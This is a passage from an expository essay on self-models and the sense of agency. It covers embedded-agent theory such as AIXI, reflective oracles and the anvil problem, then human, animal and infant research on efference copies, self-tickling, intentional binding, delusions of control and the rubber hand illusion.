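To decide what to do, the agent replaces the self-model with whichever policy would earn the most according to the environment model. This works only if ρ gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Without this "grain of uncertainty", the agent could divide by zero, as Emmy did with the $5 note.

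The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its mixture gives some weight to the universe it is in, a condition called a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a hypothesis class that meets this condition and includes every computable universe. They also prove that an alternative exists. This predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants also use it.

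Such agents can cooperate in situations where standard agents can't. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the first copy's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the other's behaviour fixed, so it always gains 1 by defecting. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do, and thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s, expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting. It therefore cooperates if s is above 3/4.

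Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring short programs leads agents to expect similarities between themselves and other agents. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two identical ones takes little more than 1,000. They prove that under this kind of prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

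They also prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. This does not guarantee cooperation, because the agents' predictions converge only for what actually happens. An agent that always defects may never find out how its twin would have responded to cooperation. Reaching an equilibrium that reflects the real similarities between the agents requires further conditions.

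The proofs concern ideal agents with access to devices that nobody can build exactly. Meulemans and colleagues see these agents as a model for agents built on today's large predictive models, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. But the proofs don't guarantee that a real model's hypotheses include an accurate description of the model itself.

This theory also keeps the boundary, because the sequence still arrives with its actions and percepts labelled. The self-model does not solve the anvil problem by itself. It might correctly predict that a smashed robot will output only zeros, but when the agent plans, it replaces the self-model with its chosen policy at every later step. The agent therefore plans as if it would still be choosing actions after the anvil fell.

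An earlier design, Self-AIXI, optimises only its next action and uses a self-model to predict its later ones. If that self-model had learned that damaged robots act badly, its prediction would count against dropping the anvil. However, Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about the environment, so it can't use its own choices as evidence about a twin.

### When the Cartesian model is good enough

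Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice, according to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write. AIXI could use such observations to model its body, and perhaps all of its hardware except the part that produces and stores its actions.

People who believe in an immortal soul still wear helmets, which suggests that someone can hold a Cartesian view of themselves and still protect their body. But people also feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. A robot might need something similar, such as sensors that lower its reward when its casing bends. It could learn to avoid bending the casing long before it learned what the signal meant.

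A modified AIXI could learn about its processor too. Suppose engineers interfere with the processor, without damaging it, so that the robot raises its left arm after choosing to raise its right. When ordinary AIXI reviews its record, it takes the left-arm movement as given, without checking whether it chose that movement. The modified agent recalculates what it would have chosen and compares this with what it sees its arm do. Mathematically, it earns the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of the environment's rules, provided a program can describe the interference. After enough such experience, it could infer that an anvil would interfere with its actions permanently.

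The modified agent still has no hypothesis in which the processor produces its choices. This does little harm while the processor is working normally, because the agent can work out its next choice by making it, which is far easier than predicting it from the state of millions of transistors. Treating its choices as free is then a good approximation, and the agent models damage to the processor as occasional interference from outside.

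The approximation gets worse as the processor becomes easier to reach. If the robot can open its own casing and install a faster processor, it needs to know what a more capable version of itself would choose, and it can't work that out in advance. It might mistake its earlier, poorly calculated choices for interference and conclude that more computing power would prevent the interference. No one has proven whether the modified AIXI would reason this way.

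## How people and animals register an event as their own doing

Artificial learners usually receive their actions already labelled as their own, while animals don't. Yet people seldom wonder whether they have just raised an arm or someone else has lifted it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

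One answer to what distinguishes raising an arm from the arm merely rising is that the person tried to raise it. In 1890, William James described patients who had lost all feeling in a limb. If a doctor asked such a patient to close his eyes and move his arm, and then held the arm still, the patient was surprised on opening his eyes to find that it hadn't moved. He had evidently done something. Wittgenstein remarks, however, that people who raise an arm don't usually try to raise it. Defenders of the answer reply that people try every time, but mention it only when they might fail.

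In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that people know their intentional actions without observation. For example, a woman writing with her eyes shut can say what she is writing. Anscombe compares this knowledge to the list a man shops from while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his record, while the man's is in what he bought.

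But people can act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. The philosopher Donald Davidson gives the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the tenth copy will be legible, but if it is, he made it legible intentionally. Anscombe's claim is therefore more convincing about what a person is trying to do than about what they achieve.

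Sydney Shoemaker's "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" (1968) is about whether a person can be wrong about whose state she is describing. It builds on another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which a woman sees a broken arm beside her after an accident and thinks it is hers, but it is her neighbour's. She is right that someone's arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. Shoemaker argues that she can't make this kind of mistake about a pain she feels, because she can't know from feeling it that someone is in pain and still wonder who that person is. He calls such judgements immune to error through misidentification.

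### The fly that kept turning

In 1950, the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt approached the question through movement, describing experiments with a fly in a striped drum. When the drum turns right, the fly turns right too, which keeps its view steady. But when the fly turns left by itself, the stripes also sweep to the right across its eyes, and the same reflex should turn it back. The usual explanation for why the fly can still turn was that the reflex switches off while it is moving by itself.

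To test whether a fly's own movement switches off its reflex to turn with its surroundings, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it in place, which reversed the direction of the motion it saw. As expected, this fly turned left when the drum around it turned right. In a stationary drum, once the fly began to turn, it kept going in circles. It should have walked normally if its own movement had switched the reflex off.

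They concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of each movement command, which they called an efference copy, and subtracts the movement's expected effect from the signal from the eyes. When the fly turns 10 degrees to the left, for example, its nervous system would subtract the visual shift that the turn should produce.

| | Movement the eyes report | Movement the copy predicts | What remains |
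|---|---|---|---|
| Normal head | 10° to the right | 10° to the right | 0° |
| Twisted head | 10° to the left | 10° to the right | 20° to the left |

The fly has nothing to correct when its head is the right way up, but when its head is twisted, it reacts as if the drum had moved 20 degrees to the left. It turns left to follow, which makes the apparent movement even larger. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called sensory change that an animal causes itself "reafference" and change from any other source "exafference".

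In the same year, Roger Sperry reported that a fish also swam in circles after he had rotated its eye by 180 degrees. He proposed a similar signal, which he called a corollary discharge. People seem to have one for eye movements. The room stays still when they glance sideways, but it appears to jump when they nudge an eyeball through the lid with a finger, because they have moved the eye without commanding its muscles.

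In 2006, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced such a signal in crickets to a single neuron. A singing male is loud enough to deafen himself. Each time he closes his wings to make a sound, this neuron fires and inhibits the cells that carry signals from his ears. When Poulet and Hedwig stimulated it in a resting cricket and played sounds, the auditory cells responded less than usual. The neuron doesn't respond to sound and doesn't drive the wings.

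The cricket's neuron inhibits a male's hearing when he makes singing movements, whether or not the expected sound follows. It does so even in a male with only one wing left, whose singing movements are silent. The inhibition would also muffle another cricket's chirp that coincided with his own, so it protects his hearing, but he can't use it to identify who made a sound.

### Why people can't tickle themselves

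To separate the two sources, an animal needs a prediction specific enough to be wrong. The standard proposal for people is the comparator, and *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* sets it out for someone who touches her left arm with her right finger:

1. An inverse model works out the command that will produce the movement she wants.
2. The command goes to her muscles, and an efference copy goes to a forward model.
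3. The forward model, which infants have to learn, predicts what she will feel.
4. When the movement ends, her brain compares the prediction with the sensation.
5. If the two match, the touch feels weaker than it would if someone else had touched her.

The efference copy plays the same role as the labelled action in Sutton and Barto's update function, which also combines the latest action with the latest observation. Many researchers also propose that a match between the predicted and actual touch makes the touch feel like the person's own doing, while a mismatch makes it feel like someone else's. This is a separate hypothesis, because a brain could use the comparison to guide a hand without producing any feeling of authorship.

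In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) tested the comparator with two robots. Volunteers moved one robot with the left hand, and the other copied the movement, stroking their right palm with soft foam. They rated these strokes as less tickly, intense and pleasant than identical ones that a robot made by itself.

The researchers then delayed the second robot by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The strokes felt more tickly as the delay grew to 200 milliseconds, and also when the foam moved at an angle of 30, 60 or 90 degrees to the hand's direction. The left hand always made the same movement and the right palm always received the same stroke, so the difference had to come from how well the movement predicted the stroke.

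The prediction may come from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. In *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1999) scanned the brains of six people as they moved a foam-tipped rod that either stroked their palm or missed it. In other conditions, an experimenter moved the rod. Areas of the cortex that process touch were less active when people stroked themselves than when the experimenter did it. Activity in the cerebellum predicted activity in these areas only during self-touch. This is consistent with a forward model in the cerebellum, but it is a correlation in a very small group.

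The brain could instead dampen a touch after it arrives, using whatever else it senses at about the same time. *Self-Generated Touch* (Gross, 2006) describes an experiment in which Paul Bays, Randall Flanagan and Daniel Wolpert compared the two possibilities. Volunteers tapped with their right index finger above their left, and a motor delivered a tap to the left finger at the same moment. On some trials the surface under the right finger was missing, so the finger hit nothing. The tap on the left finger still felt weaker than an ordinary one, which suggests that the dampening depended on expected rather than actual contact.

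### A prediction or a general damper?

Predicting a touch isn't enough to weaken the sensation. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021), in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, point out that a tickle from someone else still tickles when one sees it coming. They also found that the weakening can affect one finger and not its neighbour, so it is more selective than the weakening in crickets.

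Some of the weakening may extend to touches a person didn't produce. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022), volunteers who touched themselves while another person tickled them rated the tickling as less ticklish than usual and took longer to laugh or cry out. They couldn't use their own motor commands to predict the other person's finger movements, so a precise comparison of predicted and actual sensation can't explain this. The paper attributes it to a broader inhibition during self-touch.

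A broad inhibition lasting a fraction of a second could also explain why delayed strokes tickle more, but not why the angle of the stroke matters. It also doesn't easily explain the results of Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019). In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, they repeatedly exposed people to a fixed delay between their movement and the touch. Afterwards, delayed touches felt less ticklish than before and immediate ones more ticklish. Exposure would change a learned prediction in this way, but not a fixed inhibition. Inhibition and prediction may well operate together.

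Discover's *Why We Can't Tickle Ourselves* reports another challenge to the standard theory, which is weaker than it looks because the experiment changed only what volunteers saw. George Van Doorn and colleagues gave them goggles that showed the scene from the experimenter's position, so that the experimenter's hand felt like their own. Van Doorn thought the theory implied that they should now be able to tickle themselves, but they couldn't. A volunteer who moved the rod still sent the command to move, however, and her brain could still use that command to predict the stroke on her palm.

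None of these ratings measures the sense of agency directly, since a volunteer who finds a delayed stroke ticklish may still know that she is moving the robot.

### Steering without noticing

In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) tested whether people notice a mismatch between the movement they make and the one they see. They asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a computer-generated line instead. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, and people moved their hand the other way to keep it looking straight.

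When asked afterwards where their hand had gone, the participants greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They did little better when Fourneret and Jeannerod had them redraw the movement with their eyes closed. Their brains had registered the mismatch well enough to correct it, but the participants were hardly aware of the mismatch or the correction.

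Anscombe could accept this result by pointing out that people know an action under the description they intend. The volunteers knew they were making a straight line but were wrong about how they moved their hand.

In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) dispute the conclusion that people barely monitor their movements. They had 31 participants steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, and bent the cursor's path on 79% of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, participants reported whether the cursor had deviated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants detected 67% of the deviations and reported a deviation on 17% of the trials without one.

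Confidence averaged 4.63 when people correctly reported no deviation, and 3.69 when they had missed one. The further the cursor had strayed on a missed trial, the less confident they were. They were therefore picking up some information about deviations they didn't report. They also didn't rely on vision alone. Pereira and colleagues calculated that someone judging only by the cursor's largest visible error, with the same false-alarm rate, would have caught 42% of the deviations.

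The two experiments are compatible. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked participants which way their hand went, while Pereira and colleagues used larger deviations and asked whether anything was wrong with the cursor. Someone can sense that a movement went badly without knowing what their hand did.

### Intentional binding

When people are asked whether they caused something, they may work out an answer, so researchers have looked for an indirect measure. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) used people's judgements of when events happened. Nine volunteers watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. In separate blocks, they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Haggard and colleagues compared these reports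 with those from trials in which the key press or the tone occurred alone.

They repeated this with involuntary movements, using a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make the hand twitch. In a control condition, the same device clicked over another part of the head and caused no movement.

| What came before the tone | Shift in its reported time | Shift in the tone's reported time | Change in the gap |
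|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Haggard and colleagues used the term "intentional binding" for the way a voluntary act and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. They suggested that a specific brain mechanism produces this binding, and that the same mechanism makes events seem further apart when the person can't have caused the second one. Many researchers then used binding to measure the sense of agency.

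In a second experiment, with 12 students, Haggard and colleagues varied the delay before the tone. When the delay was the same throughout a block, the tone's perceived time shifted earlier by 97 milliseconds after a delay of 250 milliseconds, by 35 after 450 and by 11 after 650. Binding appeared to weaken as the delay grew.

The basic effect has held up better than this pattern. In *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, Tanaka (2024) ran a similar task online with 76 people and delays of 0, 250 and 500 milliseconds. The gap shrank at every delay, and most at 500 milliseconds. The tone also shifted further at 500 milliseconds than at 250, the reverse of what Haggard and colleagues had found.

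### Binding without intention

Binding also occurs when people perform no intentional action of their own. Tanaka lists studies that found it when someone else forced the movement, when one mechanical event caused another, and when people watched another person act. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported as much binding in virtual reality without an intentional action as with one, although Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) questioned those results in *Intentional binding*. According to *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children aged 4 to 11 showed similar binding in an experiment whether they or a machine started the sequence.

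The tone in these studies still has a cause, so people may be registering that one event produced another. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that there is no need to interpret binding as a measure of agency, because intention adds only a small effect, when researchers find one at all. Some studies find that adults show more binding for their own acts than for other people's. Intention might therefore strengthen binding without causing it, and researchers who want to measure agency would have to isolate intention's contribution.

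Researchers used a brain–machine interface to remove intention and movement one at a time. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention* (2025), a decoder read activity in a participant's motor cortex and triggered electrical stimulation that closed his hand, which then set off a tone. When the researchers closed his hand at arbitrary moments, without his intending it, he reported the movement as happening 171 milliseconds later than when he had intended it. When they blocked the movement but still played the tone, he reported his intention as occurring 199 milliseconds earlier. Neither change affected when he thought he heard the tone. For this participant, binding linked intention to movement, but intention did not measurably change the effect that most studies treat as the sign of agency.

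### Inferring authorship afterwards

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that an action is their own, much as they infer other causes. He doubted that the feeling of doing something comes from the process that produces the action. In his account, people rely on three clues: a thought about the action comes shortly before it (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and nothing else seems to have caused the action (exclusivity).

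Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested priority in 1999. A volunteer and a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of small objects and stopped it about every half minute. Both wore headphones. On some trials, the experimenters told the second person to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The volunteer heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

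Volunteers then rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The forced stops averaged about 52. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or just afterwards. Hearing the word shortly before the stop made people feel more responsible for something another person had done.

The volunteers' hands were on the board, though, so they did issue commands and may have helped move the cursor. In a later study by Wegner and colleagues, volunteers kept their arms still and watched themselves in a mirror while a person behind them put his arms forward, where theirs would normally be. Those who heard each instruction before the arms carried it out felt more control over the movements than those who did not. They had sent no command, so no comparator could have produced a match.

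Wegner's experiments support the claim that people can be wrong about what they caused, which is weaker than his later claim that conscious will is an illusion. Participants who gave ratings near the middle of the scale were also much less confident than someone who reports having raised her own arm. When people share a cursor or see another person's arms in place of their own, the source of a movement is hard to identify, so they rely on inference, which may not be how they usually recognize their own actions.

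### Combining the clues

There is evidence for both prediction and inference in the same task. James Moore and Haggard varied how often a key press produced a tone. When a tone was likely, people reported the press as later than usual even on trials where no tone came, so an expectation must have shifted it. When a tone was unlikely, the press shifted only if the tone came, so the tone changed when people thought they had already pressed the key. *It's Not My Fault* likewise found less binding when the outcome was a loss of money than when it was neutral or a gain.

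Cue-combination models explain this by treating each source as uncertain evidence. Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, start with a person who senses an action at time A and a tone at time T, and who expects a gap of M between an action and its effect. If she is sure that the action caused the tone, her best estimates are

action: A + (σ_A² / S) · (T − A − M)

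tone: T − (σ_T² / S) · (T − A − M)

Here σ_A², σ_T² and σ_M² are the variances of the two sensed times and the expected gap, and S is their sum. The less reliably she senses an event, the further its estimate moves. Suppose the variances are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1 and she expects a gap of 150 milliseconds. If she senses a gap of 250 milliseconds, the estimates move closer together, with the action 20 milliseconds later and the tone 60 earlier. If she senses a gap of 100 milliseconds, they move further apart, with the action 10 milliseconds earlier and the tone 30 later.

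This suggests a different explanation of the magnetic pulse result. Haggard and colleagues' volunteers reported a twitch 83 milliseconds late when it occurred alone, but a key press only 6 milliseconds late. They reported the tone 15 milliseconds late. With the tone 250 milliseconds after the movement, they would therefore have sensed a gap of about 259 milliseconds after a key press and 182 after a twitch. If they expected a gap somewhere between 182 and 259 milliseconds, the gap after a key press should seem shorter and the gap after a twitch longer, whether or not they had intended the movement.

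The model doesn't fit the figures perfectly. When the events occurred together, the reported gap was 198 milliseconds after a key press and 240 after a twitch. A pull towards one expected gap can bring two figures closer, but it can't reverse which is larger. The averages are rough with nine volunteers, so the mismatch isn't decisive, but the model explains the direction of the shifts better than their size.

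People can't always be sure what caused a tone, so Tanaka's models also estimate how likely it is that the press caused it. He compared eight of these causal models with four simpler ones, and the causal models generally predicted people's reports better. The best explanation for the shrinking gap was that people expected a tone to follow the press almost at once. They also seemed to treat the press as the cause on some trials and not on others, in proportion to how likely they thought it was. Averaging the two possibilities would have been more accurate.

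Such a framework treats the comparator's match and the thought that precedes an action in Wegner's account as clues, each with its own weight. A model that can adjust every weight could fit almost any result, so it needs independent measurements to constrain it. Tanaka measured each person's timing noise in trials where the press or the tone occurred alone, which left only the expectations and beliefs to be estimated. His volunteers reported when events happened, not whether they felt they had caused them, so it remains open whether such a model explains the sense of agency.

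### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia say that an outside force is moving their body. A patient may report that he felt his hand pick up a comb but that someone else was moving it. The neuropsychologist Christopher Frith proposed that the comparator has failed. The patient forms an intention and his arm carries it out, but without a proper prediction, the movement feels as if someone else had moved his arm.

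In 2000, Blakemore, Frith and colleagues asked psychiatric patients to compare strokes they gave themselves with strokes from an experimenter. Patients who heard voices or felt controlled by others rated the two about the same, while patients without these symptoms rated their own strokes as weaker, as healthy people do. Martin Voss and colleagues later repeated Moore and Haggard's experiment with people who had schizophrenia. The times the patients reported for their key presses shifted when a tone came, but expecting a tone made little difference. Both results point to a problem with prediction, and the second suggests that these patients relied more on what happened after they acted. Haggard and colleagues had speculated in 2002 that too much binding might lead people to claim events they didn't cause, and too little might lead them to disown their actions.

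A faulty prediction may contribute to the delusion, but it can't be the whole explanation. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient hasn't predicted the movement either, yet doesn't conclude that an alien force is moving it. Fourneret and Jeannerod's volunteers experienced mismatches throughout the session and still took the movements for their own. People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, find one hand grasping at objects against their will. They usually complain that they can't control the hand, without believing that someone else does.

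For the delusion to take hold, the person must also fail to reject the delusional conclusion, which many researchers attribute to a second impairment, in evaluating beliefs. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a way to give simulated agents a sense of control, makes a related distinction between a low level that detects that a movement has gone wrong and a higher level that works out what went wrong and why. A patient could receive an accurate error signal from the low level and misinterpret it at the higher one.

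### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

Thought insertion is a delusion in which patients say that some of the thoughts in their mind belong to another person. In a case report from 1970, one woman said that a television presenter was projecting his thoughts into her mind as if onto a screen. Patients distinguish this experience from being influenced or persuaded by someone else.

Such reports seem to refute Shoemaker. The woman knew by introspection that there was a thought, but she attributed it to the wrong person. Thoughts known by introspection should be immune to mistakes about whose they are, if anything is.

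But Shoemaker rules out the opposite mistake. He denies that someone could be aware of a mental state "from the inside", judge it to be hers, and be wrong because it was someone else's. The woman disowned a thought that was her own, and she correctly recognized that it was in *her* mind, since that was her complaint. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher concludes that such patients keep the sense that they are undergoing the thought but lose the sense that they are producing it.

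That defence saves Shoemaker's claim by narrowing it. A person may be unable to mistake whose mind a thought is in, but she can be wrong about whether she produced it. Some philosophers think this concedes too much, because having a thought normally means more than that it occurs in one's mind. They argue that if a patient has no reasons for the thought and doesn't endorse it, then in one sense it isn't hers.

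Frith extended the comparator to thoughts as well. On his account, the brain normally predicts the next thought from an intention to think it, and a thought it didn't predict seems alien. This is less convincing than the account of movement. A person can intend to reach for a cup before her hand moves, but someone who intends to think that it will rain seems already to have thought it. Unexpected thoughts are also common. Someone with a tune stuck in her head neither intended nor wanted to think of it, but she still doesn't take it for someone else's thought. Defenders can answer that the relevant preparation is unconscious, but researchers have no obvious equivalent of the delayed robot to test this.

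### The rubber hand

Gallagher's distinction between undergoing something and producing it applies to the body too. In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each volunteer's left hand behind a screen and put a rubber hand in view. They stroked both hands in time with paintbrushes for ten minutes. Many volunteers said they felt the touch where they saw the brush, and that the rubber hand seemed to be their own. The illusion was much weaker when the strokes were out of time.

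The volunteers gained a sense of ownership over the hand without a sense of agency, because they did nothing during the stroking and the comparator had no command to compare with what they felt. The illusion seems to depend on combining sight and touch, which give the same timing for the strokes but slightly different locations. It also poses little problem for Shoemaker's claim, since the mistake is about which hand someone is looking at, like the mistake about the broken arm.

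To produce each of the two feelings without the other, Andreas Kalckert and Henrik Ehrsson built a model hand whose index finger they could connect to the volunteer's hidden one. The volunteer moved the finger in some conditions, and an experimenter moved it in others. They also turned the model hand round so that it no longer pointed the way a real hand would.

| Situation | Does the hand seem to be hers? | Does she seem to be moving it? |
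|---|---|---|
| She moves the finger, and the model hand lies naturally | Yes | Yes |
| An experimenter moves the finger, and the model hand lies naturally | Yes | No |
| She moves the finger, and the model hand points the wrong way | No | Yes |

The third case is like using a cursor, which a person controls without taking it for part of her body. Kahl and colleagues cite this study for the view that ownership and agency overlap little or not at all.

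The two can still influence each other, since people usually change the world by moving their bodies. Zopf, Polito and Moore (2018), in *Revisiting the link between body and agency*, tested for this in virtual reality. Volunteers pressed a button and judged how soon a tone followed. Binding was stronger when the movement they saw matched their own than when it didn't, and this effect did not depend on whether the moving object looked like a hand.

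## How infants find out what they control

Unlike the adults in these experiments, newborns have to find out what their bodies can do, and psychologists disagree about how much they know at the start. William James wrote in 1890 that a baby experiences the world as "one great blooming, buzzing confusion". In the 1930s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that newborns don't distinguish themselves from the world, and that they build that distinction over many months by acting on things. In his account, babies first repeat movements centred on their own bodies, such as sucking a thumb. From about four months, they repeat movements to cause an effect outside their bodies, such as shaking a rattle to hear the noise.

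Rochat and Striano (2000), in *Perceived self in infancy*, argue instead that babies have an implicit sense of their own bodies from birth. When a newborn brings her hand to her face, she feels the hand touch the cheek and the cheek touch the hand. Through proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are and how they are moving, she also feels her arm move. Only touching herself produces this combination. Rochat and Striano call the baby's sense of her body implicit because it shows only in how she acts, long before she can recognise or describe herself.

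### A touch on the cheek

The earliest evidence that infants distinguish their own touch from someone else's comes from rooting, in which a newborn turns her head and opens her mouth towards a touch near the lips. *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates* (Rochat and Hespos, 1997) compared how often newborns rooted when an experimenter stroked their cheek and when their own hand happened to touch it. The newborns, who were less than a day old, rooted almost three times as often to the experimenter's touch.

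Only five newborns and 11 four-week-olds were tested, so the ratio is rough. The two kinds of touch also differed, unlike the strokes in the robot tickling experiments, because the experimenter stroked the baby's cheek while the baby's own hand just landed on it. Even if babies do respond differently to their own touch, the cause might be a general damping of touch during movement, like the inhibition that protects a cricket's hearing while it sings.

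Rochat and Striano acknowledge a "leaner" interpretation, in which babies tell two patterns of sensation apart without registering either as their own. They reply that only self-touch comes with matching proprioception, and that babies probably detect this common feature. They suggest testing this by checking whether babies group different self-caused experiences together. For example, a baby who had grown bored with one such experience might also show less interest in another.

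### Sucking for sounds

In a 1999 experiment, Rochat and Striano looked for signs that babies explore the effects of their actions. Babies sucked on a dummy that played a sound whenever they pressed hard enough. In one condition the pitch followed the pressure, and in the other it varied at random. When the pitch followed the pressure, the 18 two-month-olds more often pressed just hard enough to trigger the sound, and their average pressure was lower. The 14 newborns sucked the same way in both conditions.

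Every suck that was hard enough produced a sound in both conditions, so a simple link between sucking and sound can't explain why the two-month-olds sucked differently. Rochat and Striano concluded that these babies were attending to how the sound varied with their sucking. However, the two conditions also sounded different, and no babies heard the pressure-like sounds without controlling them, so some of the difference in sucking could be a reaction to the sounds themselves.

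The newborns' failure is also hard to interpret. In a follow-up, Rochat and Striano tested 41 newborns, who in one condition heard sounds only while they kept their sucking pressure within a certain range. The babies didn't adjust to this limit. Yet other researchers have found that newborns will change the timing of their sucking to hear their mother's voice. Newborns may be able to learn that sucking has an effect before they can control its force.

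Spisak, Benad and colleagues simulated the experiment in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* to find out what might change between the two ages. They varied seven features of a simulated baby, including its muscle strength, the noise in its movements, its preference for novelty and its ability to predict sounds, and tried all combinations in two kinds of learning program. In both, a larger memory best accounted for the older babies' behaviour, where memory means the number of past sounds the program used to choose its next suck. A newborn could therefore start behaving like a two-month-old by remembering more, without any new understanding of herself.

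### Watching one's own legs

Babies can also match what they feel with what they see. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, gave five-month-olds a choice between a live video of their own legs and a video of their own or another baby's legs that was unrelated to their current movements. The babies looked longer at the unrelated video, even when they couldn't see their real legs, so they must have been comparing the videos with the movements they felt.

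Three-month-olds showed no overall preference, although their looking was more lopsided, as if some favoured one video and some the other. John Watson, who later developed the idea with György Gergely, proposed that babies change what they look for at around this age. He described the contingency between an action and an effect, meaning how far one depends on the other, with two probabilities:

- sufficiency, P(effect | action), is how often the action brings about the effect;
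- necessity, P(action | effect), is how often the effect comes after the action.

Sufficiency and necessity are both 1 when a baby moves her legs and sees them move. Other people respond less reliably. Suppose she makes 100 sounds, and her father answers 40 of them and speaks another 20 times unprompted. The sufficiency is 0.4, and the necessity is 40/60, or about 0.67. Watson suggested that young babies seek out perfect contingency, which helps them discover their own bodies, and then switch to the high but imperfect contingency of other people's responses. The lopsided three-month-olds fit this account, but comparing babies of different ages can't show that any one baby switched.

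It is also unclear how precise the match has to be. Rochat and Striano showed babies aged one to five months two live videos of their legs, one delayed by half a second to three seconds. The babies had no consistent preference at any age or delay. Rochat and Striano inferred that babies tolerate long delays as long as the picture follows their movements reliably. But each age group had only ten babies, and a baby may notice a delay without preferring either video. For adults, a delay of a fifth of a second is enough to make their own touch feel more ticklish.

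A baby can use the match between sight and proprioception to work out whose legs she is watching, but not whether she moved them. If her mother pedals her legs for her, what she sees still matches what she feels. These studies are therefore mainly evidence about the sense of ownership. To study agency, researchers need an effect that depends on what the baby does.

### The string and the mobile

In the late 1960s, two research teams introduced an experiment that provides one. A baby lies in a crib under a mobile, and an experimenter runs a ribbon from it to one of her feet or hands. The experiment usually has three phases:

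1. In the baseline phase, the researchers measure how much the baby moves when her movements have no effect on the mobile.
2. In the acquisition phase, they connect the ribbon, so kicking makes the mobile move.
3. In the extinction phase, they disconnect it again.

*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which a ribbon connects a baby's limb to a mobile, so that moving the limb moves the mobile. Babies from about two months old move more when they are connected. By five or six months, they move the connected limb more than the others, and the difference appears within the first minute. In some studies, a second group of babies watches a mobile that moves just as often, but regardless of what they do. These babies move less than those who control the mobile, so seeing it move isn't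 enough to explain the increase. However, the effect has been harder to reproduce in recent studies than the early ones suggested.

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) used motion-capture cameras to record both the baby and the mobile. They tested 16 babies aged three to four months and added a phase in which an experimenter moved the mobile before the babies could, during which the babies' foot movement fell by 34%. Once a ribbon connected one foot to the mobile, the correlation between their movements rose from 0.24 to 0.73, and most babies gradually became more active.

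Babies moved less when the experimenter controlled the mobile, which counts against the idea that they kick because a moving mobile excites them. Sloan and colleagues think this also challenges the standard explanation, reinforcement, in which the mobile's movement rewards kicking. But reinforcement strengthens an action that comes before a reward, so it doesn't imply that a baby should kick more when the mobile moves regardless of what she does.

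To look for a moment of discovery, Sloan and colleagues wrote a program that found the sharpest rise in each baby's rate of movement. One boy's rate nearly doubled about 95 seconds after they attached the ribbon. A girl's rate was still rising slowly after six minutes, though she too would have passed the usual test for learning, which looks only at the total increase. Sloan and colleagues interpret the sudden rises as babies realising that they control the mobile. This is plausible, but every baby whose activity varies has a sharpest rise, so finding one does not by itself show that the baby has realised anything.

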